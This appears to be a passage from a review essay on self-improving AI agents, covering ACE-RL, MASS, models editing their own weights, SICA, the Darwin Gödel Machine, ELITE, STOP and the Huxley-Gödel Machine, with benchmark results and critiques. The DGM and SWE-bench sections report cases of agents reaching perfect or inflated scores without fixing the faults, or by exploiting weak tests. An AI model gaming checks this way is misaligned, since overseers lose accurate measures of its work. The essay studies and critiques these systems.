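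Their method, ACE-RL, measures the value of an edit by trying it out. Suppose an edit $u$ turns the playbook for task $q$ into $P'$. The actor makes a fresh attempt $\tilde\tau$ with $P'$, and the score of that attempt, between 0 and 1, becomes the edit's reward. An insight $z$ earns the average reward of the valid edits $\mathcal{C}(z)$ that the curator derived from it:

$$r(u) = R_q(\tilde\tau_u), \qquad r(z) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}(z)|}\sum_{u \in \mathcal{C}(z)} R_q(\tilde\tau_u)$$

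An edit that leaves the playbook unchanged earns nothing. The actor's reward is its own score on the task.

In each round, the actor makes four attempts at a task, and the method picks one at random. The reflector draws two insights from it, and the curator makes three edits from one insight and one from the other. Testing the four edits takes four more attempts. Suppose one of the three edits leads to a success and everything else fails. The first insight earns $1/3$ and the second earns 0. Training then compares each output only with others made from the same input:

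$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_G}{\sigma_G + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A positive $A_i$ makes similar outputs more likely. Training therefore reinforces the first insight even though the attempt it describes failed.

For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained the same models with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, rewarding only the actor. They used a 0.6-billion-parameter model for Mastermind, a code-guessing game, and MBPP, a set of short Python problems. They used a 4-billion-parameter model for AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and for software repair in MiniSWEBench. The table shows the average best score in three attempts at held-out tasks, after equal training computation.

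| Benchmark | ACE-RL with notes | Lead over actor-only model, three independent attempts | Lead over actor-only model with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastermind | 0.78 | 0.089 ± 0.015 | 0.037 ± 0.018 |
| MBPP | 0.99 | 0.120 ± 0.026 | 0.167 ± 0.032 |
| AppWorld | 0.67 | 0.042 ± 0.041 | 0.070 ± 0.055 |
| MiniSWEBench | 0.34 | 0.095 ± 0.034 | 0.080 ± 0.039 |

The leads on AppWorld are little more than one standard error. These standard errors cover only variation between tasks. Kim and colleagues trained each method once, so another training run could give different leads.

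On MBPP and AppWorld, the actor-only model fell further behind when it used notes than when it made three independent attempts, so its own notes seem to have made it slightly worse. Developers who haven't trained a model for a note-taking harness may get better results by letting it retry without notes.

ACE-RL's lead could also have come entirely from training a better actor. To test this, Kim and colleagues reran the trained model and discarded every edit, so each attempt began with an empty playbook. On MBPP, the model scored 0.977 after three attempts without notes and 0.987 with them, so nearly all of the lead there came from the actor. On MiniSWEBench, the notes added 0.090 ± 0.040, about as much as the whole lead over independent attempts. On Mastermind, the notes helped for three attempts and then stopped helping, and after eight attempts the run without notes was very slightly ahead.

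Each playbook serves only one task, so at test time the agent is retrying with notes, and its notes on one bug don't help with the next. The lasting change is in the weights, because training produced a model that writes better notes about tasks it has never seen. Kim and colleagues call the loop of attempts and notes "recursive self-improvement", and they say they mean only this loop, with fixed weights and a fixed harness. Their definition is looser than the one used here, because the improvement procedure doesn't change.

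### Training on the agent's own work

The second route turns the agent's output into training data. An early version, STaR, samples a model's reasoning on many problems, trains the model on the reasoning that reached correct answers, and repeats. This works when the correct answers are known, but open-ended research has no such answers to check against, and there may be no better judge available than the model itself.

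Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) present MASS in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*. In this method, a single model does the work, proposes better ways of organising it and judges the results. Each cycle has two stages. In the first, the model writes a plain-text workflow for each training task. The workflow specifies several subagents, what each should do and report back, and the order in which they work. Copies of the model carry out the workflow. The model then compares the result with the best one so far and uses its own comments to propose the next workflow.

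In the second stage, the model runs the best workflow for each task 18 times and ranks the results in pairwise comparisons. The top 15 records go into the training set and the next one into a validation set. Lee and colleagues remove the workflow from the main agent's prompt before fine-tuning, so that the model learns to follow it without being told to. The fine-tuned model then fills all three roles in the next cycle.

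They ran two cycles on Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.5 wrote the training tasks, which were research-programming projects in finance, pharmacy and robotics. Eight tasks supplied 119 records in the first cycle. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 served as outside judges, and neither the agent nor the workflow search had access to their verdicts. On three held-out projects, the judges preferred the new model to the original in 53.9% of decided comparisons after one cycle and 69.9% after two.

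Public benchmarks gave a more mixed result.

| Benchmark | Original model | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (% solved) | 28.8 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| MLR-Bench (judges' score out of 10) | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (share of checklist met) | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| DSBench (normalised score) | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (% passed) | 37.5 | 35.3 | 35.2 |
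| SWE-bench Verified (% passed) | 62.6 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise performance per output token, which rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 on the first four benchmarks. This ratio can rise because the work gets better or because the model writes less. On DSBench the score rose by only 2%, so most of the gain there must come from shorter output, which saves money but doesn't improve the data science.

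The clearest gain is that the agent finishes more often. This contributed to the largest rise in score, on MLR-Bench, where a run that produces no research paper scores zero. The original model delivered 31 papers in 60 runs, and the model after two cycles delivered 50. The average score of delivered papers fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.88. On AstaBench, the number of reports also rose while their average score fell. The later model may have finished harder projects that the original abandoned, so the averages don't prove that quality fell.

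Lee and colleagues compared training on multi-agent records with training on records of a single agent working alone. The single-agent version won 64.0% of comparisons with the original model, while the first-cycle MASS model won 68.3% with about 31% fewer training tokens. These results cover five tasks, four of which were training tasks for both versions. The MASS model had also trained on four other tasks, and the extra variety may explain part of its lead. But outside judges helped choose the best checkpoint of the single-agent version, which should have favoured it.

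With no special instructions, the first-cycle model won 62.4% of comparisons with the original across 11 projects. In another control, both models received the same general instruction to organise a team, and the first-cycle model's share of wins fell to 53.5%. Much of its advantage therefore came from organising a team without being asked, which the original could also do when instructed. The original model delegated work in 1 of 110 runs, and the model after two cycles did so in 87.

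Whether MASS is recursive depends on the question that the update equation left open. Its written procedure stays fixed, but the model that proposes workflows and judges results changes in every cycle. Lee and colleagues found some evidence that the model improves in those roles too. Its agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 93% over two cycles. When the original model carried out both its own workflows and those of the first-cycle model, the first-cycle model's workflows won 64% of the time. Because the same model carried out both sets, this result is better evidence of improvement in proposing workflows than the agent's own scores are.

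### Editing weights without training

In fine-tuning, a training algorithm uses gradients to adjust each of a model's weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, removed the training algorithm and gave a model a Python session in which it could read and overwrite its own weights, a method they call self-rewriting. The model also received its graded answers to practice problems and could run itself up to 20 times.

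In one session, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 began with a report that 80.5% of its answers had run into the length limit, although 96% of those it finished were correct. It compared its internal states on 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and took the direction $u$ from one average to the other. It then weakened that direction slightly in two weight matrices:

$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

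The edit removes 5% of $uu^{\top}W$, the part of the matrix's output that lies along $u$. Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Fan and colleagues then added an outside check. Before the model could submit an edit, their software tested it on practice problems that the model could not read during the session, and the model decided what to do with the result. It withdrew the edit in five of eight sessions. Two of the three edits it submitted significantly improved scores on held-out problems, by 4.0 and 6.6 points. The larger gain came from raising one setting by the same amount in every layer of one type, after which fewer answers ran out of tokens. On one problem, the original model had repeated a single sentence 549 times until it hit the token limit. The edits seem to have helped the model stop, which is a useful but narrower improvement than better mathematical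 reasoning.

Fan and colleagues report that the accuracy of the model in use rose and never fell over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the last, so the gains did not build on each other. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a design in which gains could accumulate. An edit that passes a hidden test becomes part of the model, and the edited model writes the next edit.

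Smaller models failed. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit, and most of its code didn't run. The 4-billion version added random noise to its weights, then solved none of its own test problems, and withdrew its edits only at the end. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its held-out accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not have detected a drop in accuracy.

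Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. They may be right, but their comparison includes only one session for each of the smaller models. The 27-billion-parameter model made its successful edits under a shorter answer limit, which allowed more tests. Under the limit that all four sizes shared, it too withdrew its edit, and no model improved itself. The repairs of deliberately damaged copies are better evidence for an effect of size, because all four sizes attempted them under the same answer limit. The 27-billion-parameter model raised its copy's accuracy from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged original, and the smaller models recovered nothing. However, the undamaged model did the editing, and the fault was conspicuous because one weight was 1,397 times the median in its matrix.

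### Self-correction, self-confirming labels and lost diversity

The sessions that worked all had graded answers to learn from. Jie Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024) that models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without such outside feedback. A model that thinks every day has 24 hours, even when the clocks change, will probably make the same mistake when it checks its answer.

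Later work has narrowed this finding without overturning it. Chen and colleagues describe an analysis in which unaided revision still helps somewhat when the model can check an explicit constraint, such as a word limit, but helps less with open-ended reasoning. A study of literary translation with nine models found that revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved faithfulness less reliably. A model can apparently improve how an answer reads without detecting that it is wrong. Reflexion and ACE don't contradict Huang and colleagues, because the test failures and error messages they use come from outside the model.

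A poor judgment does more damage when it becomes a training label. Suppose the coding agent treats every day on which the clocks change as 25 hours long, which is true in autumn but not in spring. It writes code and a test that both use 25 hours, so the code passes. If the agent trains on the result, the next version will be more likely to repeat the error, and its score will rise. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop. They cite research in which a model wrote programs and tests together, and the tests shared the programs' faults. In another case, training rewarded a model for giving consistent answers to questions about images. The answers agreed more often, but the model attended too little to the images.

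MASS risks the same problem because one model produces the work and judges it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the risk, and the outside judges give some reassurance that the model did not merely learn to produce work that it rates highly itself. The ranking step was also lenient, with 15 of 18 records going into training, so the model's verdicts could exclude very little at that stage. They mattered more during the search for workflows. A longer series of cycles with stricter selection would be a harder test.

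Selection can also reduce diversity even when every label is correct. Suppose 2% of an agent's successful repairs use an unusual method. If training keeps 15 successful repairs at random, the chance that none of them uses it is $0.98^{15}$, or about 74%. The next version will probably use the method less often, making it even more likely to be missing from the next sample. The agent may get better at ordinary bugs but lose the only method that works on an unusual bug. This loss can go unnoticed in average scores for several rounds. If it continues and the outputs also get worse, the result is model collapse.

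### Does improvement follow the quality of the evaluator?

Chen and colleagues arrange the signals that guide self-improvement in a hierarchy. Formal verifiers such as proof checkers are at the top. The checker for the proof language Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so an agent that revises proofs against it has almost no chance of keeping a wrong one. Test suites, trained reward models and models acting as judges are in the middle. Intrinsic self-assessment, in which a model judges its own output, is at the bottom. Chen and colleagues claim that demonstrated self-improvement tracks this order, and that violating it leads to self-confirming loops and collapse.

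Research on self-correction supports the bottom of the ranking, and the success of repair loops in code and formal mathematics supports the part near the top. Self-rewriting also fits, but less clearly. The largest gains came after Fan and colleagues added the hidden test, but the new protocol also let the model compare up to four edits at once, so the test may not account for all of them.

However, training can collapse even with a strong evaluator. Kim and colleagues also trained the three ACE roles using the same task scores but a learned estimate of how much credit each output deserved. This version's performance on AppWorld fell to zero, while ACE-RL reached 0.67. Both used the same evaluator, so it can't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues themselves cite a result by Lin in which a model trained on code with a checkable pass-or-fail reward improved and then collapsed, sometimes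 almost to zero, within the same run. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that collapse follows from violating the hierarchy, because the reward was sound.

Models can also improve by judging their own work. Self-Verified Distillation gives a model questions without answers and has it filter its own solutions, which improves its performance in mathematics, science and coding. When the model served as its own judge, MASS improved according to outside judges, but its scores fell slightly on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench, where tests determine the results.

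Some of the correlation may also reflect how easy the gains are to measure, because it counts only "demonstrated" improvement. Researchers can use a proof checker or a test suite both to guide improvement and to measure it convincingly. Without either, an agent might improve just as much, but nobody could show it. The tasks differ as well, because models have had a great deal of training in mathematics and code, which also have good checkers.

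A fairer test would keep the tasks, model and method the same and change only the evaluator. Lee and colleagues came close to this in their workflow search. On 11 of 12 tasks, with the original model in every role, the search took no more than 20 rounds to find a workflow that all the outside verdicts preferred to no workflow. Using GPT-5.5 only as the evaluator helped less than using it as both evaluator and proposer, and they conclude that weak proposals slowed the search more than weak judgments did. The experiment is small, and one unanimous win in 20 rounds is a lenient standard. Still, it suggests that the hierarchy is a better guide to whether we should trust an accepted change than to how much an agent will improve.

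## Agents that rewrite their own code

Besides storing what it learns in notes or weights, a coding agent can change the program that runs it. Suppose its editing tool can only overwrite whole files. To correct one line in a two-thousand-line file, the model has to write out the whole file again, which is slow and risks losing other parts of it. The agent could instead edit its own source code to add a command that replaces a single passage, and use that command in every later task.

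Agents that modify themselves now usually change their harness, the code around the model, mostly for practical reasons. A new command is a few dozen lines of Python that a developer can read before running, which isn't possible with a change to a weight matrix. Developers can also test the edit without a training run and undo it by restoring the old file. Researchers who pay for access to a company's model usually can't change its weights. The drawback is that the model stays the same, so the agent can only get better at using the abilities the model already has.

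### From a separate designer to an agent that edits itself

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) used a meta agent to write new agents in code, and those agents did the tasks. In each round, the meta agent started from an archive of earlier designs, described a new idea and implemented it as a single function. It reviewed the design twice for novelty. The system then scored the new agent on validation tasks, and the meta agent could repair it up to five times if it crashed. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) sums up this loop as sample, evaluate, iterate. The meta agent itself did not change between rounds.

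Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, removed the separate designer. Their agent, SICA, also keeps an archive of past versions and their scores. The best version so far looks through the archive, chooses an improvement and edits its own codebase. Ren and colleagues describe an earlier self-editing system, Gödel Agent, in their survey. Robeyns and colleagues don't consider it a full coding agent, because its special tools change only small parts of the program and its developers tested it on language and mathematics questions.

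SICA ranks its versions by a utility that combines the score on a problem with the cost in dollars and the time in seconds:

$$U = 0.5\,p_{\text{score}} + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{p_{\text{cost}}}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{p_{\text{time}}}{300}\right)\right)$$

Running out of time halves the result. Under this formula, an agent that gives up at once and spends nothing earns 0.5, about as much as one that solves the problem with nearly all of its ten dollars and five minutes. This didn't cause visible trouble in the experiment, where the average problem cost about two dollars and took about two minutes, but it shows how much the choice of the best agent depends on the weights.

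SICA's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% during a 15-round run that cost about $7,000. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects that people have checked are solvable. One of the agent's first changes was to replace its whole-file editor with more precise tools. Its progress was uneven, with scores of 47% after round 9, 27% after round 13, 53% after round 14 and 51% after round 15. The jump between rounds 13 and 14 was 13 tasks, and without repeat runs of the same version, it's hard to say how much of it came from better code. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, rose only from 65% to 71%.

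In a second experiment, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, SICA improved very little. The main agent often just passed the question to a sub-agent running o3-mini, a model that already did well on both. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that crude reasoning steps in the harness can disrupt a model trained to reason on its own. Editing the harness seems to help most where the old harness hindered the model.

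### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues developed a similar agent at about the same time in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). The team included Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, who had written *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) begins with one simple agent that has a command shell and a whole-file editor, then produces 80 more, one per round. Its main difference from SICA is that any working agent in the archive can become a parent, even one with a poor score.

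The cycle starts with the choice of a parent. If agent $i$ solves a share $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and already has $n_i$ working children, its chance of selection is

$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. Suppose an archive holds three agents. The first solves 50% of its tasks and has four children, the second solves 40% and has none, and the third solves 20% and has nine. Their weights are 0.100, 0.269 and 0.005, so their chances of being selected are 27%, 72% and 1%. The second agent is the most likely parent because it has no children, even though the first scores higher.

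Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses the parent by reading its source code and the record of a task it failed. The model must suggest one improvement that would help with any repository and write it up as a request to a software engineer. It also sees the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, so it could slip an answer into the request. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

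The parent then carries out the request on its own code. In one round, it replaced the whole-file editing command with one that swaps a piece of text only if it occurs exactly once in the file. Many later agents in the archive descend from the resulting agent. Other edits made the agent try a task several times and use a model to choose the best attempt.

Testing happens in stages because it is expensive. The first ten tasks test whether the new agent can still edit code at all. If it can, it gets 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent gets another 140 if it solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two.

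The DGM stores every new agent that runs and can still edit a codebase, and discards the rest. On SWE-bench, 41 of the 80 new agents could still do so. The best agent's ancestors include two versions that scored worse than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded those versions and lost their descendants, including the best agent.

### What self-modification and the archive contributed

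The DGM's score on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had checked solved 51.0% of the same tasks, so the search roughly matched a hand-built design. On Polyglot, a set of short exercises in six programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

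Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row shows the effect of removing self-modification. This version used a fixed designer, as in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, and still achieved 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Most of the improvement therefore came from repeatedly editing and testing an agent, and a smaller part from having improved agents do the editing. The archive mattered more. Without it, one bad edit hampered every later version, and the system gained almost nothing.

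In these comparisons, each version ran for the same number of rounds, but not at the same cost. A full DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the fixed-designer version and the version without an archive each cost about $10,000. The full system probably cost more in part because more of its agents got past the first ten tasks and went on to longer tests. On the full system's budget, the cheaper versions could have run for about twice as many rounds, though this might not have helped much, since the fixed designer's gains tapered off early. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, where it scored a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they report no repeats on SWE-bench or for the reduced versions.

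A side experiment showed that an agent could get a perfect score without fixing the fault the score was supposed to measure.

The DGM is partly recursive by the definitions used here. The agent that makes the edits can change, but the rules for choosing parents, diagnosing failures, and testing and storing new agents stay fixed. Later systems such as Hyperagents can edit more of that procedure.

The DGM's and SICA's gains were also large partly because their first agents could do so little. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists published results for several systems that started much higher on SWE-bench Verified. Live-SWE-agent, which writes new tools while it works, went from 70.6% to 75.4%, and SWE-Pruner, which trims the context, went from 70.6% to 72.0%. The systems used different models and methods, so the list isn't a controlled comparison. Still, an agent that begins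 with a whole-file editor can make easy improvements that a well-built agent already has.

### ELITE: merging changes without task scores

Testing whether an edit to a harness helped costs much more than making the edit. Testing one DGM agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026), Ren, Rong and colleagues asked whether an agent could decide which changes to keep without running any tasks. (Zhe Ren is also the first author of the survey by Ren and colleagues.) Their method, ELITE, has two stages.

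In the first stage, the model reads the current agent's source code and a short history of past edits. It proposes seven improvements, each aimed at one weakness, and seven copies of the agent each implement one proposal. Simple scripts then check that each copy compiles, loads its tools and has changed only permitted files. These checks do not measure how well a copy performs.

In the second stage, the model compares the surviving copies and picks one to three to read in full. It identifies which changes work together, overlap, conflict, or are unfinished or too complicated. It then writes the chosen changes into the original agent as one consistent edit. If the result passes a stricter set of checks, including a trial run of the agent's main steps, it becomes the next agent. Otherwise the old agent is kept. The process repeats for ten rounds.

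In one round, for example, one copy could report whether a shell command had succeeded but hung when the command produced a lot of output. Another could read long output but didn't report success or failure. The merged version kept both improvements, returning all 100,000 lines of a test command's output with the correct exit code.

Ren, Rong and colleagues compared ELITE with the DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which rates an agent partly by its descendants' performance. All three started from the same harness and used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DGM and HGM guided their searches with scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks from large repositories. The table shows averages over three runs.

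| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE trails the DGM by less than one task out of 60 and HGM by less than two. The comparison favors the DGM and HGM, because they used those tasks to choose their agents and ELITE did not. On the two benchmarks that none of the systems used in their searches, ELITE leads by three to five tasks out of 50 in most comparisons, with little variation between runs. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE came last of the three on SWE-bench Pro, at 45.6%, and first on the other two benchmarks, though the DGM and HGM had only one run each.

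ELITE finished its search in 4.9 hours, 8.8 times faster than the DGM (43.2 hours) and 3.2 times faster than HGM (15.7 hours). Ren, Rong and colleagues caution that these ratios depend on the settings. The DGM edited one agent at a time, while ELITE edited up to seven at once. Cost is a better basis for comparison, at about $8 for ELITE, $45 for the DGM and $30 for HGM. These costs also reflect how far prices have fallen since 2025. The DGM's search in this comparison included 810 task evaluations and cost less than six cents per evaluation, so avoiding evaluations no longer saves much money when the model is cheap.

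In one run on SWE-bench Pro, most of the improvement came in the first successful round. Ren, Rong and colleagues later scored all seven copies from that round. Six solved between 76.7% and 83.3% of the tasks, and the seventh solved 3.3%. The merged agent solved 81.7%, less than the best copy, and the remaining rounds added only three more tasks. It is surprising that six different edits to an agent that scored 60.0% each helped about as much. Their benefits may overlap, or an unedited copy might also have scored higher if run again alongside them. Ren, Rong and colleagues report only one score for the initial agent.

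A later experiment makes it less likely that ELITE only repairs badly built agents. It started from mini-swe-agent, an established harness, and used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. In a single run, the score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 83.3%, and the scores on the other two benchmarks rose by 8 and 6 points.

In another single run, the system tested all seven copies on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks in each round and kept the one that scored highest. This raised the Pro score more than merging did, to 91.7%, but the resulting agent scored only 70.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot. Without the scripted checks, the final agents averaged 59.4% on Pro and did worse than the initial agent on all three benchmarks.

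Calling ELITE "evaluation-free" is slightly misleading. It uses no task scores, but the model is instructed to shortlist the copies with the strongest improvements, which requires judging their quality. In Chen and colleagues' hierarchy of evaluators, a model judging its own output belongs at the bottom, yet these agents improved a great deal on outside tests. Self-judgment may work unusually well for source code, because a model can often see from reading it that a tool hangs or hides an error. The judgment was still far from reliable. In the run that Ren, Rong and colleagues examined closely, two of the five accepted updates lowered the score on SWE-bench Pro, and nothing inside the loop could have detected these drops.

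### What a coding score can show

In a SWE-bench task, an agent receives a repository and a description of what to change, and the resulting code is tested. A higher score shows that the agent passes more of those tests with the model it was run on. What else the score shows depends partly on the tasks, and papers that report "SWE-bench" results have used quite different ones.

| Search | Tasks that guided it | Tasks behind the main result |
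|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50 from SWE-bench Verified, 50 from LiveCodeBench, two home-made sets | The same 50 from SWE-bench Verified |
| DGM, 2025, SWE-bench | Up to 200 from SWE-bench Verified | The same set |
| DGM, 2025, Polyglot | 10, then 50 | The full benchmark |
| DGM and HGM, 2026 | 60 from SWE-bench Pro | The same 60 |
| ELITE | None | The same 60 from SWE-bench Pro |

SICA's 53% and the DGM's 50% therefore don't show which system is better. The tasks are also less varied than the benchmarks' names suggest. The web framework Django accounts for 153 of the DGM's 200 tasks. The 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks on which ELITE did so well are the ones the DGM used in its second stage of testing, and 25 of them come from Django and 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx. The email program Tutanota accounts for 15 of the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks.

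The tests can also be wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken. If that share held among the 60 tasks used here, 18 would be broken. If no correct solution could pass those 18, a perfect programmer would score at most 70%, but ELITE's agents averaged over 85%. Either this selection contains fewer broken tasks, or the agents passed some of them anyway. An agent could pass a broken task by guessing a detail that the test requires but the description leaves out, such as the exact name of a function, or by submitting a faulty solution that the test is too weak to catch.

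The comparisons still have some value despite the broken tests, since every agent faced the same ones. But some of the newly solved tasks may reflect better guesses about what the tests check for, which wouldn't help a maintainer. This casts more doubt on the DGM's and HGM's gains on SWE-bench Pro than on ELITE's, because a search that selects by test results can favour edits that exploit the tests' faults. Experienced programmers could assess how much this matters by reviewing the solutions to the roughly 15 tasks that the initial agent failed and the final one passed, without seeing the test results.

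Even perfect tests would measure only how well an agent repairs other people's software. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at this also gets better at editing itself, since both are coding tasks. The full DGM scored higher than the version with a fixed designer, which gives the assumption some indirect support. The share of new agents that could still edit code is less clear evidence. It was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% with the fixed designer, but it was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, which did modify itself.

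## Attempts to improve the improvement procedure itself

An agent that gets better at its tasks doesn't necessarily get better at producing successors. Zhang and colleagues built the DGM on the premise that the two go together in a coding agent, but producing a successor also requires deciding what to rewrite. Suppose one version of the agent has learned a lot about time zones and repairs more reported bugs than any other version. That knowledge is little use when it edits its own harness. A second version repairs fewer bugs but records which past edits to the harness helped. A search that ranks versions by repaired bugs will rank the first version higher, although the second may have better descendants ten rounds later.

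### An improver that edits itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote the improvement procedure as a short program and applied it to itself. An improver $I$ takes a scoring function $u$, an existing solution $s$ and a language model $L$, and returns a new solution:

$$s' = I(u, s, L)$$

Their first improver, the seed, asks the model for several better versions of the solution, scores them and returns the best. The solution can be any piece of code, including the improver's own. All that is missing is a way to score an improver, and for this they use the average score of the solutions it returns on a set of tasks $D$:

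$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big), \qquad I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

In the first round, the seed prompts GPT-4 for better versions of the seed, tests them on the tasks and returns the one that produced the best solutions. That version does the editing in the second round.

The main task was to predict the labels of ten-bit strings, where a hidden subset of the bits determines each label and some of the labels given to the program are wrong. Over five runs with GPT-4, average scores on fresh puzzles rose during the first few rounds. The model rewrote the simple seed into versions that kept several promising solutions or varied how much they explored. Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers on five other problems. It beat the seed on all of them, scoring 75.1% against 21.2% on one logic problem but only 22.1% against 20.6%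 on an assignment problem. GPT-4 could not have tailored the improver to the bit puzzle, because its prompts during self-improvement contained only the improver's code and a general description of the score.

With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average performance fell. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs produced a gain of at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable changes but implemented them badly. Some of its improvers made random replacements in the text, which did little harm to a short solution but damaged the improver's longer code.

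Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes. It does meet the definition used here, since the improver produced in one round carries out the next. They also point out that their score measures how well an improver solves ordinary problems, and an improver that does this better is not necessarily better at improving improvers. In an early version, a flaw in the scoring code gave some programs an "accuracy" of over 1,000% because they returned their predictions in an unexpected array shape.

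### Valuing an agent by its descendants

A more direct way to judge an agent as a parent is to look at its offspring. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, do this for coding agents that edit themselves. They borrow the biologist's term "clade" for an agent together with all its descendants, and define the agent's *clade-metaproductivity* as the expected performance of the best agent that its clade will contain when the search ends. Nobody can know this during the search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it by pooling every test that any member of the clade has taken so far:

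$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed in the clade of } a}{\text{tests passed} + \text{tests failed in the clade of } a}$$

Suppose a search has produced two agents with two children each, and every agent has taken ten tests.

| | Own tests passed | First child | Second child | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Agent B | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 18 of 30 (60%) |

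Agent A has the better score, but both of its edits made things worse. If A and B were the only candidates for the next parent, the DGM's formula would pick A 73% of the time. HGM draws a random number for each agent and expands the agent with the highest draw. Each number comes from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 that lies near the clade's pass rate and narrows as tests accumulate. HGM would pick B about 78% of the time at the start of the search and about 94% with three quarters of the budget spent, because it sharpens the distributions as the budget runs down.

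HGM also separates making agents from testing them. The DGM runs a batch of at least ten tests on each new agent, whereas HGM chooses after every test whether to run another or create a new agent. Under the published settings, the number of agents grows roughly as the number of tests to the power 0.6, so 800 tests allow about 55 agents. Promising agents get most of the tests, which moves each clade's pooled average towards the scores of its best members. Otherwise, a parent with one excellent child and four broken ones would have a poor average despite having the best descendant.

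After the searches finished, Wang and colleagues checked how well each method's ranking had predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. They excluded the agent's own tests and the branch containing the best descendant from HGM's estimate, since including them would have made the prediction partly circular. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with each agent weighted by its number of tests, HGM's estimates had a correlation of 0.78 with the outcome. The correlation for the agents' own scores was 0.29 in the DGM's search and 0.44 in SICA's. Without the weights, HGM's lead is much smaller (0.51 against 0.41 and 0.44), though on Polyglot it is larger. Each method was also evaluated on its own family tree, so the correlations don't compare predictions of the same outcomes. For a new agent, which has no descendants, HGM can use only the agent's own score.

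The better predictions brought a modest gain in performance. From a shared starting agent that solved 40.0% of the 60 tasks, HGM reached 56.7%, the DGM 53.3% and SICA 50.0%, so HGM solved two more tasks than the DGM. On Polyglot it led by 3.4 points. The saving in computation was larger. On SWE-bench Verified, HGM used 517 allocated processor-hours and the DGM used 1,231, though some of that saving came from running tests and edits in parallel, which is unrelated to clades.

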